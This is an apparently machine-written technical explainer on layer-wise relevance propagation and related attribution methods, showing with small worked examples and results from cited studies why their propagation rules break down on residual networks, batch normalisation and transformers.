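# Why rule-based attribution methods fail to transfer to newer neural network architectures

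## What is rule-based attribution, and what does it assume about a network?

Rule-based attribution is a family of techniques for explaining a single output of a neural network. A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a score for the class "rooster", by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer has many units, and each unit computes one number, its activation, from the numbers in the layer below. An attribution gives each input feature (a pixel, a word, a column of a table) a score for how much it contributed to the output. For images, researchers usually draw the scores as a coloured overlay, called a heatmap or simply a map.

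One can get such scores by changing parts of the input and recording what happens to the output, or by computing the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as each input value changes. Rule-based methods instead start from the output value, called relevance, and divide it among the units of the layer below, then among the units of the layer below that, and so on down to the input. Each kind of layer has a fixed formula for this division, called the propagation rule. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the best-known family of these methods.

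Rule-based attribution is appealing partly because it is fast, with each explanation taking about one backward pass through the network. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues report hundreds of explanations per second on a graphics processor. They also note that the methods rely on the model's structure, so someone has to design the backward pass for each type of layer. The first designers made their rules for plain feed-forward networks and for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, and the rules contain assumptions about those networks.

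### Relevance and conservation

Attribution is easy when the model is linear. If the output is $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, the contribution of feature $i$ is $w_i x_i$. These contributions add up to the output minus $b$. They depend on the input, so a feature can matter in one photograph and not in another. Their signs distinguish evidence for the output from evidence against it. The gradient has none of these properties, since it equals $w_i$ for every input.

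A deep network offers no such clean list of terms, because nonlinear steps mix the features again and again. LRP keeps the additive idea and applies it one layer at a time. Its central requirement is conservation: the relevance that enters a layer from above must equal the relevance that leaves it below. Writing $R_i^{(l)}$ for the relevance of unit $i$ in layer $l$,

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_i R_i^{(1)}.$$

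If every layer meets this requirement, the scores on the input features add up to the output. The wider attribution literature uses a similar requirement called completeness, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines as attributions summing to the output minus the output at some baseline input.

Conservation is a weak constraint on its own. Bach and colleagues present LRP as a set of constraints that many different algorithms could satisfy, and they use a counterexample to show that satisfying them doesn't guarantee a meaningful explanation. If a linear model's output is divided among its features in proportion to the absolute size of each term, the shares add up to the output, but every feature gets the same sign as the output, including the features that pushed against it. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*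 (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) gives a more extreme example, in which assigning the whole output to the first pixel of every image also conserves relevance. The content of an LRP explanation therefore comes mostly from the propagation rule.

### The rules at work on a small network

A network with two inputs is enough to see what the rules do. Let the inputs be $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$. Two hidden units each apply a ReLU, the function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

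$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) = 3, \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) = 1.$$

The output is $h_1 + 2h_2 = 5$, so there are 5 units of relevance to hand back.

In the general notation, unit $i$ feeds unit $j$ through a weight $w_{ij}$ and contributes $x_i w_{ij}$. The sum that unit $j$ receives, including its constant bias $b_j$, is $z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j$. The epsilon rule divides the relevance of unit $j$ in proportion to these contributions:

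$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(z_j)} \, R_j.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the denominator away from zero. With $\varepsilon = 0$, $h_1$ and $h_2$ receive relevance 3 and 2, which are their contributions to the output. The first input contributed 2 to $h_1$ and the second contributed 1, so the relevance of 3 splits into 2 and 1. For $h_2$, the contributions were 2 and −1, which sum to 1, so the relevance of 2 splits into 4 and −2. In total, the first input receives 6 and the second receives −1.

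A simpler calculation gives the same pair. Near this input both ReLUs are on, so the network computes $(x_1 + x_2) + 2(x_1 - x_2) = 3x_1 - x_2$, whose gradient is (3, −1). Multiplying each entry by the input value, a method called Gradient × Input, gives (6, −1). *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that this agreement holds for every network whose only nonlinearity is the ReLU. To see why, suppose the relevance of unit $j$ is already its value times its gradient, $z_j g_j$. When we put that into the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 0$, the $z_j$ in the denominator cancels, leaving $x_i \sum_j w_{ij} g_j$, which is the value of unit $i$ times its own gradient. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) gives this derivation and notes that the gradient version needs no stabiliser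 because it involves no fraction, while an explicit epsilon rule needs one and produces noisy or damped scores as a result. With an oversized $\varepsilon$ of 1, for example, the small network's map becomes roughly (2.92, −0.21), and almost half of the total relevance of 5 is lost.

Two other common rules favour positive contributions. The gamma rule, which Samek and colleagues credit to Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, boosts the positive weights by a factor that the user picks:

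$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i (w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_k x_k (w_{kj} + \gamma w_{kj}^+)} \, R_j,$$

where $w^+$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. The z+ rule ignores negative contributions altogether:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}^+} \, R_j.$$

The z+ rule is the limit of the gamma rule as $\gamma$ grows without bound. It is also a special case of the alpha-beta rule of Bach and colleagues, which weights positive and negative contributions separately. (The two formulas above omit biases because the small network has none.) Under this rule, $h_1$ still passes back 2 and 1, since both of its weights are positive. Unit $h_2$ has one positive weight, on the first input, and passes its entire relevance of 2 to that input. The resulting map is (4, 1).

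| Rule | First input | Second input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon rule with ε = 0, or Gradient × Input | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| Gamma rule, γ = 0.25 | 5.33 | −0.33 | 5 |
| Gamma rule, γ = 1 | 4.67 | 0.33 | 5 |
| z+ rule | 4 | 1 | 5 |

All four maps are computed correctly and conserve the 5 units, but they disagree on whether the second input counted for or against the output. The sign of its relevance changes at $\gamma = 0.5$, though nothing in the network singles out that value. The second input raises $h_1$ by 1 and lowers $h_2$ by 1, and $h_2$ counts twice as much as $h_1$. The epsilon rule adds the positive and negative effects together, whereas the z+ rule discards the negative one.

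Such disagreement is common in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite an experiment in which Krishna and colleagues ran six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Some propagation rules discard part of the evidence, and Samek and colleagues base their case for using them on experience with deep image classifiers. In a deep network the gradient changes so sharply from one input to the next that it resembles noise, an effect known as shattered gradients, and a rule that follows the gradient closely gives noisy results too. They therefore advise keeping the unstabilised rule for simple functions, such as the very top layers. They recommend the epsilon rule for the fully connected layers near the output, and the gamma or alpha-beta rule for the convolutional layers further down, where the separate positive and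 negative effects of a single pixel are hard to identify anyway. Such an assignment of a propagation rule to every layer is called a rule set. Practitioners developed these rule sets on particular convolutional networks, and they have no comparable experience with a new architecture.

DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP, compares each unit's activation with its activation on a baseline input. *Robust Explainability* (2021) attributes this design to the problem of saturated units, whose gradients are close to zero. Guided Backpropagation passes the gradient backward as usual but also sets negative gradients to zero when they reach a ReLU.

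### Deep Taylor decomposition

Bach and colleagues chose their rules largely by hand. Montavon and colleagues then supplied a derivation, deep Taylor decomposition, which starts from a standard tool of calculus. Near a reference point $\tilde{x}$, a smooth function is approximately its value there plus a sum of slopes times distances:

$$f(x) \approx f(\tilde{x}) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\tilde{x}) \cdot (x_i - \tilde{x}_i).$$

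If $\tilde{x}$ is a root point, meaning that $f(\tilde{x}) = 0$, the terms of the sum add up to approximately the output, and each term can serve as the attribution of one feature. An ideal root point for a picture of a building would be the same picture with only the building blurred out.

Expanding a whole deep network at once works badly. Good root points are hard to find, and a nearby one may be an image that people can't distinguish from the original, which explains nothing. Montavon and colleagues instead use a small expansion for each unit. They model a unit's relevance as its activation times a constant, $R_j \approx c_j \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(z_j)$, expand this function around its own root point, and use the resulting terms as the relevance shares of the units below. Treating $c_j$ as a constant is an approximation because it also depends on activations, and later critics have challenged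 it.

The second hidden unit of the small network, $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, carries relevance 2 at activation 1, so its constant is 2. While the unit is on, its slopes are 1 for the first input and −1 for the second. Its activation first reaches zero where the two inputs are equal, and there are many such points to choose from:

- The origin, (0, 0), lies at distances (2, 1) from the actual input. Slopes times distances times the constant give (4, −2), the shares under the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 0$.
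- The point (1, 1), which one reaches by shrinking only the positively weighted input, lies at distances (1, 0). It gives (2, 0), the shares under the z+ rule.
- The nearest root in a straight line, (1.5, 1.5), lies at distances (0.5, −0.5) and gives (1, 1). Montavon and colleagues derive a further rule from this choice, for inputs that may take any real value.

Each pair adds up to 2. So the framework replaces a choice among formulas with a choice among reference points, which one can at least argue about. Samek and colleagues use it to explain that the unstabilised rule produces noisy maps because its reference point is at the origin, far from any real input. A positive $\varepsilon$ moves the reference point closer to the data.

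The derivation requires a root point to exist, and Montavon and colleagues guarantee one by requiring that no bias be positive. The unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + 1)$, which has a positive bias, has no root point among non-negative inputs because its output there is always at least 1. The z+ rule also assumes that inputs are non-negative, as they are for layers that follow a ReLU.

Their first experiment was designed to meet these conditions. They trained a network with 400 hidden units to detect a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 next to a distractor digit from 4 to 9, and kept every bias at or below zero throughout training. Deep Taylor maps then summed to the network's output, as the theory predicts. Expanding the whole function around its nearest root lost a large fraction of the relevance, and squared gradients assigned much of it to the blank border of the image. For CaffeNet and GoogLeNet,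 two large image classifiers of the time, they had to improvise by treating positive biases as extra units that could absorb relevance and skipping the normalisation layers on the way back. The evidence for those two networks is a set of pictures in which the maps highlight a shark's dorsal fin or a cat's head. The pictures look persuasive, but the researchers did not measure how skipping the layers affected the explanation.

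### What the rules take for granted

Bach and colleagues wrote down the form a unit must have for their formulas to apply directly:

$$x_j = g_j\Big(\sum_i h_{ij}(x_i)\Big).$$

Rule-based attribution assumes that each input passes through its own function, the results are added, and a final function $g_j$ acts on the total. In ordinary networks, this means a weighted sum followed by an activation function with one input. The rules need this form because they divide relevance among the inputs according to each one's separate contribution. Some layers already did not fit in 2015, when Bach and colleagues proposed a Taylor approximation for one of them, the local renormalisation used in some image classifiers. Layer normalisation, which nearly every transformer uses in some version, rescales a whole vector by its own mean and spread, so each result depends on all the inputs. The same is true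 of softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive shares that add up to one. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) identifies these two operations as the places where a vision transformer breaks conservation.

The activation function must also output zero when its input is zero, as ReLU and the hyperbolic tangent do. A sigmoid outputs 0.5 when its inputs cancel out exactly, so the unit can have relevance that no input contributed, and the epsilon rule then divides by a number close to zero. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* finds that the epsilon rule gives different results from the other methods in this situation. Negative activations cause a smaller problem for the gamma rule. A positive weight on a negative input makes a negative contribution, which the rule boosts along with the contributions of other positive weights.

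Rule-based attribution assumes that a network's layers form a chain. The conservation equation sets the total relevance in one layer equal to the total in the next, which covers all the relevance only if none of it bypasses a layer. A skip connection adds a block's input directly to the block's output. Relevance can then flow back through the skip connection, and a sum over the units inside the block misses the relevance that does.

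The rules also assume that the weight $w_{ij}$ is the same for every input once the model is trained, and they credit the whole contribution $x_i w_{ij}$ to $x_i$. In attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to combine information from different words, the network computes the weights from the input. The contribution is then bilinear, meaning it is a product of two quantities that both depend on the input, and the rule gives no reason to credit one and ignore the other. Samek and colleagues use $x \cdot y$ as an example of a function that a first-order expansion cannot explain, because near the origin the two variables matter only jointly. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) lists Gradient × Input and the epsilon rule among the methods that do not fully account for such interactions. Detaching one factor, which means treating it as a constant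 in the backward pass, avoids the problem, but the result explains a slightly different model.

Biases, finally, should be small. When the unstabilised rule divides the relevance of unit $j$, the inputs together receive

$$\sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j \Big(1 - \frac{b_j}{z_j}\Big).$$

A positive bias absorbs relevance, and a negative bias adds it. If the first hidden unit of the small network had a bias of −2, its activation would drop from 3 to 1 and the output from 5 to 3, but the map would still be (6, −1), which sums to 5. With a bias of +2, the output would be 7 and the map would still sum to 5. The effect compounds in a deep network because the biases in each layer multiply the relevance by further factors.

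### Three ways for a map to fail

The effect of a failed assumption depends on which assumption it is. In the simplest case, no rule exists for part of the network. Lee and Millan Arias (2025) observe in *Always Keep Your Promises* that LRP has historically required someone to define rules by hand for each layer, and that attention and residual (skip) connections each needed new ones. Without these rules, the method cannot run as intended. A missing rule can still go unnoticed, because much LRP software overrides the automatic gradient calculation layer by layer. Where nothing overrides it, an ordinary gradient may flow through and mix with the relevance.

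In other cases a rule exists and runs, but relevance is lost or added, as happened with the oversized stabiliser and the negative bias. This failure is easy to detect by adding up the scores and comparing the total with the output. How much it matters is harder to judge. A loss that shrinks all scores by the same factor preserves their relative sizes, but the oversized stabiliser cut the first input's score by about half and the second's by about four fifths.

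The most troublesome maps conserve relevance but still misdescribe the model, so checking the sum cannot reveal the error. A useful test is implementation invariance, which requires that two networks computing the same function receive the same attribution. For example, we can add two more hidden units to the small network, both computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, and connect them to the output with weights +1 and −1. They cancel for every input, so the network computes the same function as before. Gradient × Input still gives (6, −1), but the z+ rule counts the unit with the positive weight and ignores the one that cancels it, so its map changes from (4, 1) to about (3.33, 1.67). The total is still 5, but two thirds of a unit of relevance has moved from $x_1$ to $x_2$ because of connections that have no effect on any output.

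One can reasonably expect a rule-based method to describe a network's inner workings and its scores to change when those workings do. But anyone who defends the method this way gives up the claim that the scores describe how the output depends on the input, which is how most people read a heatmap.

### Measuring faithfulness

Researchers rarely know the correct attribution for a real network, so they test an attribution's faithfulness, which is the degree to which it matches what the network does when its inputs change. The most direct test is leave-one-out, in which they remove one feature, usually by replacing it with a neutral value, and measure how far the output falls.

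With zero as the neutral value, removing the first input of the small network lowers the output from 5 to 1, so that input scores 4. Removing the second raises the output from 5 to 6, so it scores −1. The leave-one-out map is therefore (4, −1), which matches the z+ map of (4, 1) only on the first input and the epsilon map of (6, −1) only on the second. The epsilon rule overstates the first input because it extends the local slope all the way to zero, past the point where $h_2$ switches off and stops falling. The leave-one-out scores also add up to 3 rather than to the output of 5, so a method that conserves relevance cannot in general reproduce them.

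For images with thousands of pixels, testers remove features cumulatively. In a deletion test, they start from the full input, remove the highest-scoring features first, and plot the output as they go. If the map is faithful, the curve should drop early. In an insertion test, they start from an empty input and add the highest-scoring features first, so a faithful map should produce a curve that rises early. Tests of this type on images are often called pixel-flipping.

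A related score is the area between two deletion curves, one made by removing the most relevant features first and the other by removing the least relevant first. A large area means that the ranking separates features the output depends on from features that matter little to it. Lee and Millan Arias use an area of this kind to compare two versions of LRP on VGG, an older convolutional network, and report 1.77 for their general-purpose version and 1.69 for a specialised implementation.

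These curves depend only on the order of the features, so a good area score supports the ranking but doesn't test the sizes or signs of the relevance scores. In the small network, both the epsilon map and the z+ map rank the first input above the second. Under either map, removing the most relevant input first gives outputs of 5, 1 and 0, and removing the least relevant first gives 5, 6 and 0. The two maps therefore get the same area score, although one of them has the wrong sign for the second input by the leave-one-out test.

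Another weakness of all these measures is that removing inputs creates unnatural ones. A photograph with a few hundred pixels set to grey resembles nothing in the training data, and Samek and colleagues note that deep networks can behave in unintended ways even slightly outside the range of natural inputs. If the output drops, the lost pixels may have mattered, or the grey patches may have disrupted the classifier. Sarpong and Commey list such changes, called off-manifold perturbations, among the common failure modes of attribution. One remedy is to fill the gap with values that are plausible given the rest of the input and average over them. That requires an estimate of how all the features depend on one another, which is hard to model for images or text.

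The replacement value can even change the sign of an input's score. If the neutral value for the small network's second input were 2 instead of 0, removing that input would lower the output from 5 to 4. Leave-one-out would then give it a score of +1, the same as the z+ rule did.

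## Why do skip connections and batch normalisation upset the rules?

ResNet, a family of image classifiers, consists largely of residual blocks. A residual block passes its input $x$ through a few convolutional layers, which compute some function $F(x)$, and its skip connection adds $x$ back:

$$y = F(x) + x.$$

The layers inside the block only have to learn a correction to $x$, which makes very deep networks easier to train. If the block changes the size of its data, the skip path needs a small linear layer $W_s$ to make the two sizes match, and the block computes $F(x) + W_s x$. ResNet-50, a widely used residual network, has 16 of these blocks in a row, each with three convolutions. A batch normalisation layer follows every convolution and rescales its output.

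The usual LRP rules leave some choices open when applied to skip connections and batch normalisation, and those choices change the attribution map. The rules can be applied to both components because the addition in a skip connection is a weighted sum in which every weight is 1, and batch normalisation in a trained network multiplies each number by one constant and adds another.

### Where the two paths meet

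Relevance propagating backward through a residual block reaches the addition first, where someone has to decide how to split it between the skip path and the block's layers.

The obvious answer is to treat the addition like any other unit and apply the epsilon rule. If the skip path carries 3 and the block carries 1, the skip path gets three quarters of the relevance. The difficulty is that the two numbers often have opposite signs. A skip path usually carries the output of a ReLU, which is never negative, while the last layer inside a ResNet block is a batch normalisation, which can output any number. Suppose the skip path carries +10 and the block −9. The sum is 1, and suppose its relevance is also 1. Several ways of dividing it are available:

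| Way of dividing | Skip path | Block |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the contributions (epsilon rule, ε = 0) | 10 | −9 |
| Among positive contributions only (z+ rule) | 1 | 0 |
| In proportion to absolute size | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Evenly | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Everything to the block | 0 | 1 |

Every row adds up to 1, so conservation can't decide between them.

Proportional division is reasonable because the shares match what each path did. Removing the skip path would lower the sum by 10, and removing the block would raise it by 9. But the shares are so large that one unit of relevance becomes 19 units of positive and negative relevance, which have to cancel further down. If nothing cancels on the way, three such additions in a row turn 1 unit into 6,859.

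When the two values added at a skip connection nearly cancel, the size of their relevance shares depends on how much relevance the layers above assign to the sum. In Gradient × Input, a unit's relevance is its value times its gradient, so a sum close to zero carries little relevance and the shares stay moderate. A rule set can remove this dependence on the unit's value, for example by splitting relevance equally between the two paths at a later addition, whatever their values. A sum of 0.1 may then receive a relevance of 1, and if that sum came from +10 and −9.9, the shares are 100 and −99. Transformers also use skip connections and have the same instability.

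Dividing by absolute size prevents any share from exceeding the relevance that came in, but it gives the block a positive score of 0.47 even though the block lowered the sum by 9. The effect on the map depends on the rule used inside the block. Under the epsilon rule, the inputs that drove the block's output down to −9 get positive relevance, so evidence against the class appears as evidence for it. The z+ rule avoids this reversal because it gives relevance only to inputs that pushed the block's output up, but this means the inputs responsible for the −9 get none.

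The simplest option is to divide the relevance evenly between the two paths at each addition. This conserves the total, but the relative scores on the input are the same as if we had sent the full relevance down both paths. Every route from the output back to the input crosses each of the 16 additions in ResNet-50 exactly once, so halving the relevance at each addition divides every input score by the same number, $2^{16}$ or 65,536. Without halving, the total would be too large by that factor, but the map would look identical after rescaling.

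Researchers still divide relevance equally among the inputs to an addition. *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2025), on predicting how long equipment will keep working, does this and presents it as the unstabilised LRP rule, but that rule gives equal shares only when the inputs contribute equally. *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (2026) instead estimates how much each path contributed, so when a block barely changes its input, most of the relevance goes through the skip path.

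Skip paths that contain a linear layer cause an additional problem. In ResNet this layer is typically a 1×1 convolution with a stride of 2, so it reads only every second position in each direction, or a quarter of all positions. Relevance that returns through it can land only on that quarter, which leaves a regular grid on the map. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Nyiri and Gibaru, 2025) attributes the artefacts in earlier ResNet maps mostly to this step. Its own version of LRP avoids dividing by small sums and accepts that the scores are correct only up to a common factor. The two paths of a residual block therefore return relevance on different scales, and simply adding it produced artefacts too. Nyiri and Gibaru rescale each path so that its total relevance is the same at the bottom of the block as at the top. This requires dividing by a sum that may be small, and they acknowledge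 skip connections as the one exception to their claim of having removed such divisions.

### A test of splitting rules on ResNet-50

In *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (European Conference on Computer Vision, 2024), Otsuki, Iida and colleagues compare two ways of dividing relevance between the skip path and the block: symmetric splitting, which divides it evenly, and ratio-based splitting, which divides it in proportion to the absolute size of their outputs. They argue for ratio-based splitting because, when the skip path leaves its input unchanged, the block's output is exactly the change that the model's parameters made, so a larger change should receive a larger share. They use the z+ rule for the convolutional, pooling and fully connected layers, and pass relevance through batch normalisation unaltered.

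Their main measure is the insertion score minus the deletion score, where higher is better. They computed it on 1,000 images from ImageNet, a standard dataset with 1,000 classes, and 1,000 from a dataset of 200 bird species.

| Method | ImageNet | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Original LRP | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| Score-CAM | 35.5 | 45.7 |
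| Grad-CAM | 37.1 | 45.3 |
| Ratio-based LRP | 54.5 | 58.2 |

Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a baseline image to the actual one. Grad-CAM, the strongest competing method on ImageNet, bypasses most of the network by weighting the activations of the last convolutional layer by their average gradients to produce a coarse map. Score-CAM also builds a weighted map from activations.

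The ratio-based splitting rule accounts for only a small part of LRP's improvement on ResNet from 1.1 to 54.5, according to the paper's ablations, in which the researchers switched off one ingredient at a time. With even division at every skip connection, the score is 51.7, so the ratio-based rule adds 2.8 points. When Otsuki and colleagues send no relevance through the skip paths that leave their input unchanged, the score is still 51.0, however they divide relevance at the other skip paths. The 2.8-point gain may well be real, but these ImageNet figures come from a single run. On the bird images, where they repeated the experiment five times, the final method's scores had a standard deviation of 1.0.

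A much larger gain comes from a step unrelated to skip connections. Before scoring a map, Otsuki and colleagues round its values into eight bins, a step they call heat quantisation, because the raw relevance concentrates too heavily in irrelevant regions. One variant, apparently among those that send no relevance through unchanged skip paths, scores 51.0 with rounding. Without it, the score falls to 37.6, about the same as Grad-CAM's. They do not report rounding Grad-CAM's maps, and a fairer comparison would round both.

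It is also odd that rounding helps, since insertion and deletion tests normally use only the order of the pixels, and rounding can change that order only by creating ties. So unless the test averages scores over patches before ranking them, the 13.4 points must come from the order in which it removes tied pixels, which LRP does not determine.

Neither rounding nor relevance on the unchanged skip paths can explain the gap between 1.1 and 37.6. The z+ rule, the way skip paths with linear layers were handled and the baseline's implementation are all possible causes. If the baseline used the unstabilised rule, that rule's noise on deep networks would lower the baseline's score even without skip connections.

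Otsuki and colleagues also checked conservation on 100 images. At three depths of the network, the total relevance matched the predicted probability exactly. Their formula guarantees this, so the check confirms that the code is correct but gives little evidence about whether the relevance went to the right place. The map they score is rounded, and its values generally no longer add up to the output.

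### Batch normalisation as a fixed scale and shift

During training, batch normalisation subtracts the mean of the current batch of examples and divides by their spread. After training, the network uses stored values for both, so the layer computes

$$\mathrm{BN}(z) = s \, \frac{z - \mu}{\sigma} + t,$$

where the mean $\mu$, the spread $\sigma$, the scale $s$ and the shift $t$ are all constants. This makes it easier to handle than local renormalisation, which divides by a quantity computed from the current input and for which Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, proposed a separate extension of LRP.

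Even so, a constant shift is enough to make the map depend on how we write the network down. Suppose a convolution has two inputs that contribute 3 and 1, so their sum is 4. The batch normalisation after it has a mean of 3, a standard deviation and scale of 1, and no further shift, so its output is 1. Suppose the relevance of that output is also 1.

A common choice, and the one in Otsuki and colleagues' method, is to pass relevance through the normalisation unchanged. The convolution then receives a relevance of 1 and the epsilon rule divides it in the ratio 3 to 1, giving (0.75, 0.25). Alternatively, one can merge the normalisation into the convolution before explaining anything. A convolution with weights $w$ and bias $b$ followed by batch normalisation is the same function as a single convolution with

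$$w' = \frac{s}{\sigma}\, w, \qquad b' = \frac{s}{\sigma}\,(b - \mu) + t.$$

In the example, the weights stay the same and the bias becomes −3. The contributions 3, 1 and −3 add up to 1, and the epsilon rule assigns (3, 1) to the inputs and leaves −3 on the bias.

The difference hardly matters within this one channel, where both versions attribute three times as much to the left-hand input as to the right, but it does once there are other channels. We can call the existing channel A and add a channel B, in which the same two inputs contribute 1 and 2 and the mean is 1, so its output is 2. The network's output is the sum of the two channels, 3.

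| | Left-hand input | Right-hand input | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing through, channel A | 0.75 | 0.25 | – |
| Passing through, channel B | 0.67 | 1.33 | – |
| **Passing through, total** | **1.42** | **1.58** | – |
| Merging, channel A | 3 | 1 | −3 |
| Merging, channel B | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| **Merging, total** | **4** | **3** | **−4** |

The two maps now differ on which input matters more. Passing relevance through reduces channel A to a quarter of its contributions but channel B only to two thirds, because batch normalisation subtracts a larger mean from A.

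Merging has stronger theoretical support. Gradient × Input gives the same answer however the network is written, and on ReLU networks the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 0$ should agree with it. It does with merging, but not with passing through. Leave-one-out is less decisive. If the two channels feed directly into the sum, removing the left-hand input lowers the output by 4 and removing the right-hand one lowers it by 3, as in the merged map. If each channel has a ReLU after it, as most do, the drops are 2 and 3, and the ranking from passing through is correct.

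Merging also fails to conserve relevance across the inputs, since their scores add up to 7 for an output of 3. The missing −4 is assigned to the biases, which the heatmap doesn't show. Passing relevance through conserves it exactly because this method ignores the subtraction.

Under the z+ rule, the two approaches give the same result here, because the rule ignores negative biases. They differ when the merged bias is positive and absorbs relevance, or when the learned scale $s$ is negative. Suppose channel A had a scale of −1 and a mean of 5. Its output would still be $-(4 - 5) = 1$, but both inputs would now reduce it. Passing relevance through would still give them (0.75, 0.25). In the merged version, both contributions are negative, so the z+ rule assigns all the relevance to the bias.

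### Rewriting the network first

Canonisation replaces a network with an equivalent one that suits the rules better. *Measurably Stronger Explanation Reliability via Model Canonization* (2022) describes it as taking advantage of the fact that rule-based attributions depend on implementation. Since the map changes with how the network is written, one can write it in the form for which the rules work. Merging batch normalisation is the standard case. This doesn't make LRP implementation invariant in general, because many other rewritings remain. For instance, it would not remove the two cancelling ReLU units that altered the z+ map of the small network.

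In an early test, *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks*, Guillemot, Heusele and colleagues (2020) compared merging the normalisation layers with skipping them on the way back. They trained small networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). For the convolutional network on CIFAR-10, merging produced a clearer contrast between object and background, especially in pictures with a busy background. On MNIST, the convolutional maps barely changed. For fully connected networks with batch normalisation, the maps highlighted the whole centre of the image with or without merging, even though the networks classified more than 97% of the digits correctly. Guillemot and colleagues call these maps unusable and suspect that the cause is the digits' fixed position in the image.

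All of these judgements are visual. Guillemot and colleagues assumed that a good map highlights what a person would highlight, so if a network relied on the background, even a perfect explanation would fail their test. They name a quantitative measure as the next step.

The dependence on implementation can affect pruning as well as visual explanations. *Pruning by explaining* (Yeom, Seegerer et al., 2021) uses relevance scores to identify the most relevant weights and filters when shrinking a convolutional network. This procedure compares channels, and the two-channel example shows that the comparison can change with how normalisation is handled. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng et al., 2025) cites both of these works as demonstrations that LRP is not implementation invariant.

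*Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (Pahde, Yolcu et al., 2022) shows that how easy the merging is depends on the order of the layers. In the image classifiers VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet, batch normalisation directly follows a convolution and the formula above applies. Merging is harder if the normalisation comes before the convolution, because convolutions usually surround their input with zeros. The normalisation's shift does not apply to those zeros, so the merged bias has to vary with position. In the paper's example, with a shift of 1, a 3×3 input and a 2×2 filter of ones, the bias has to be 1 in the corners, 2 along the edges and 4 in the interior. A standard convolution can't represent this because it has only one bias per channel.

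DenseNet is harder still. Each of its blocks receives the outputs of many earlier blocks and applies batch normalisation, then a ReLU, then a convolution, so the ReLU separates the normalisation from the convolution it needs to be merged with. Pahde and colleagues move the ReLU before the normalisation and change its threshold. With a mean of 3 and a scale of 1, for example, the new ReLU keeps values above 3 and replaces everything else with 3, which the normalisation then turns into 0. The network's output is unchanged, but a unit that used to output 0 now passes 3 to the merged convolution, where a bias of the opposite sign cancels its contribution. The epsilon rule will give that unit relevance even though it has no effect on the next layer.

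### What merging does to measured faithfulness

Pahde and colleagues then measured the effect on images from 50 ImageNet classes. They tested faithfulness with a deletion test, which blurs the most relevant regions first and averages the fall in the output, so higher is better. They used three rule sets. The first applies the z+ rule everywhere (also known as Excitation Backprop). The other two apply the epsilon rule to fully connected layers but differ in the rule for convolutions: one uses the z+ rule, and the other uses an alpha-beta rule that gives positive contributions a weight of 2 and negative ones a weight of 1. Each entry shows the score before and after merging.

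| Network | z+ everywhere | z+ and epsilon | Alpha-beta and epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.35 → 0.36 | 0.36 → 0.39 | 0.38 → 0.39 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.32 → 0.32 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.24 → 0.27 | 0.28 → 0.30 | 0.29 → 0.20 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.15 → 0.31 | 0.26 → 0.33 | 0.25 → 0.33 |

DenseNet gains the most from merging, even though silent units may pick up relevance. Before merging, its maps concentrated on small groups of pixels that mattered little to the network. The maps were also unstable when the input changed slightly. With the combination of z+ and epsilon, merging reduced a measure of this instability from 0.63 to 0.19. ResNet-18 gains nothing in faithfulness. For ResNet-50 on another photograph dataset, Pascal VOC, the changes range from 0 to 0.03.

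Merging can also do harm. On EfficientNet, it lowers the score of the alpha-beta rule set by almost a third, while the scores of the other two rule sets improve. Pahde and colleagues conclude that alpha-beta is a poor choice for this network. They may be right, but alpha-beta had the highest score of the three before merging, so anyone who had selected a rule set on the original network would have picked the only one that merging makes worse. EfficientNet also contains gates, which multiply one activation by another, and these needed a separate rule that sends all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate.

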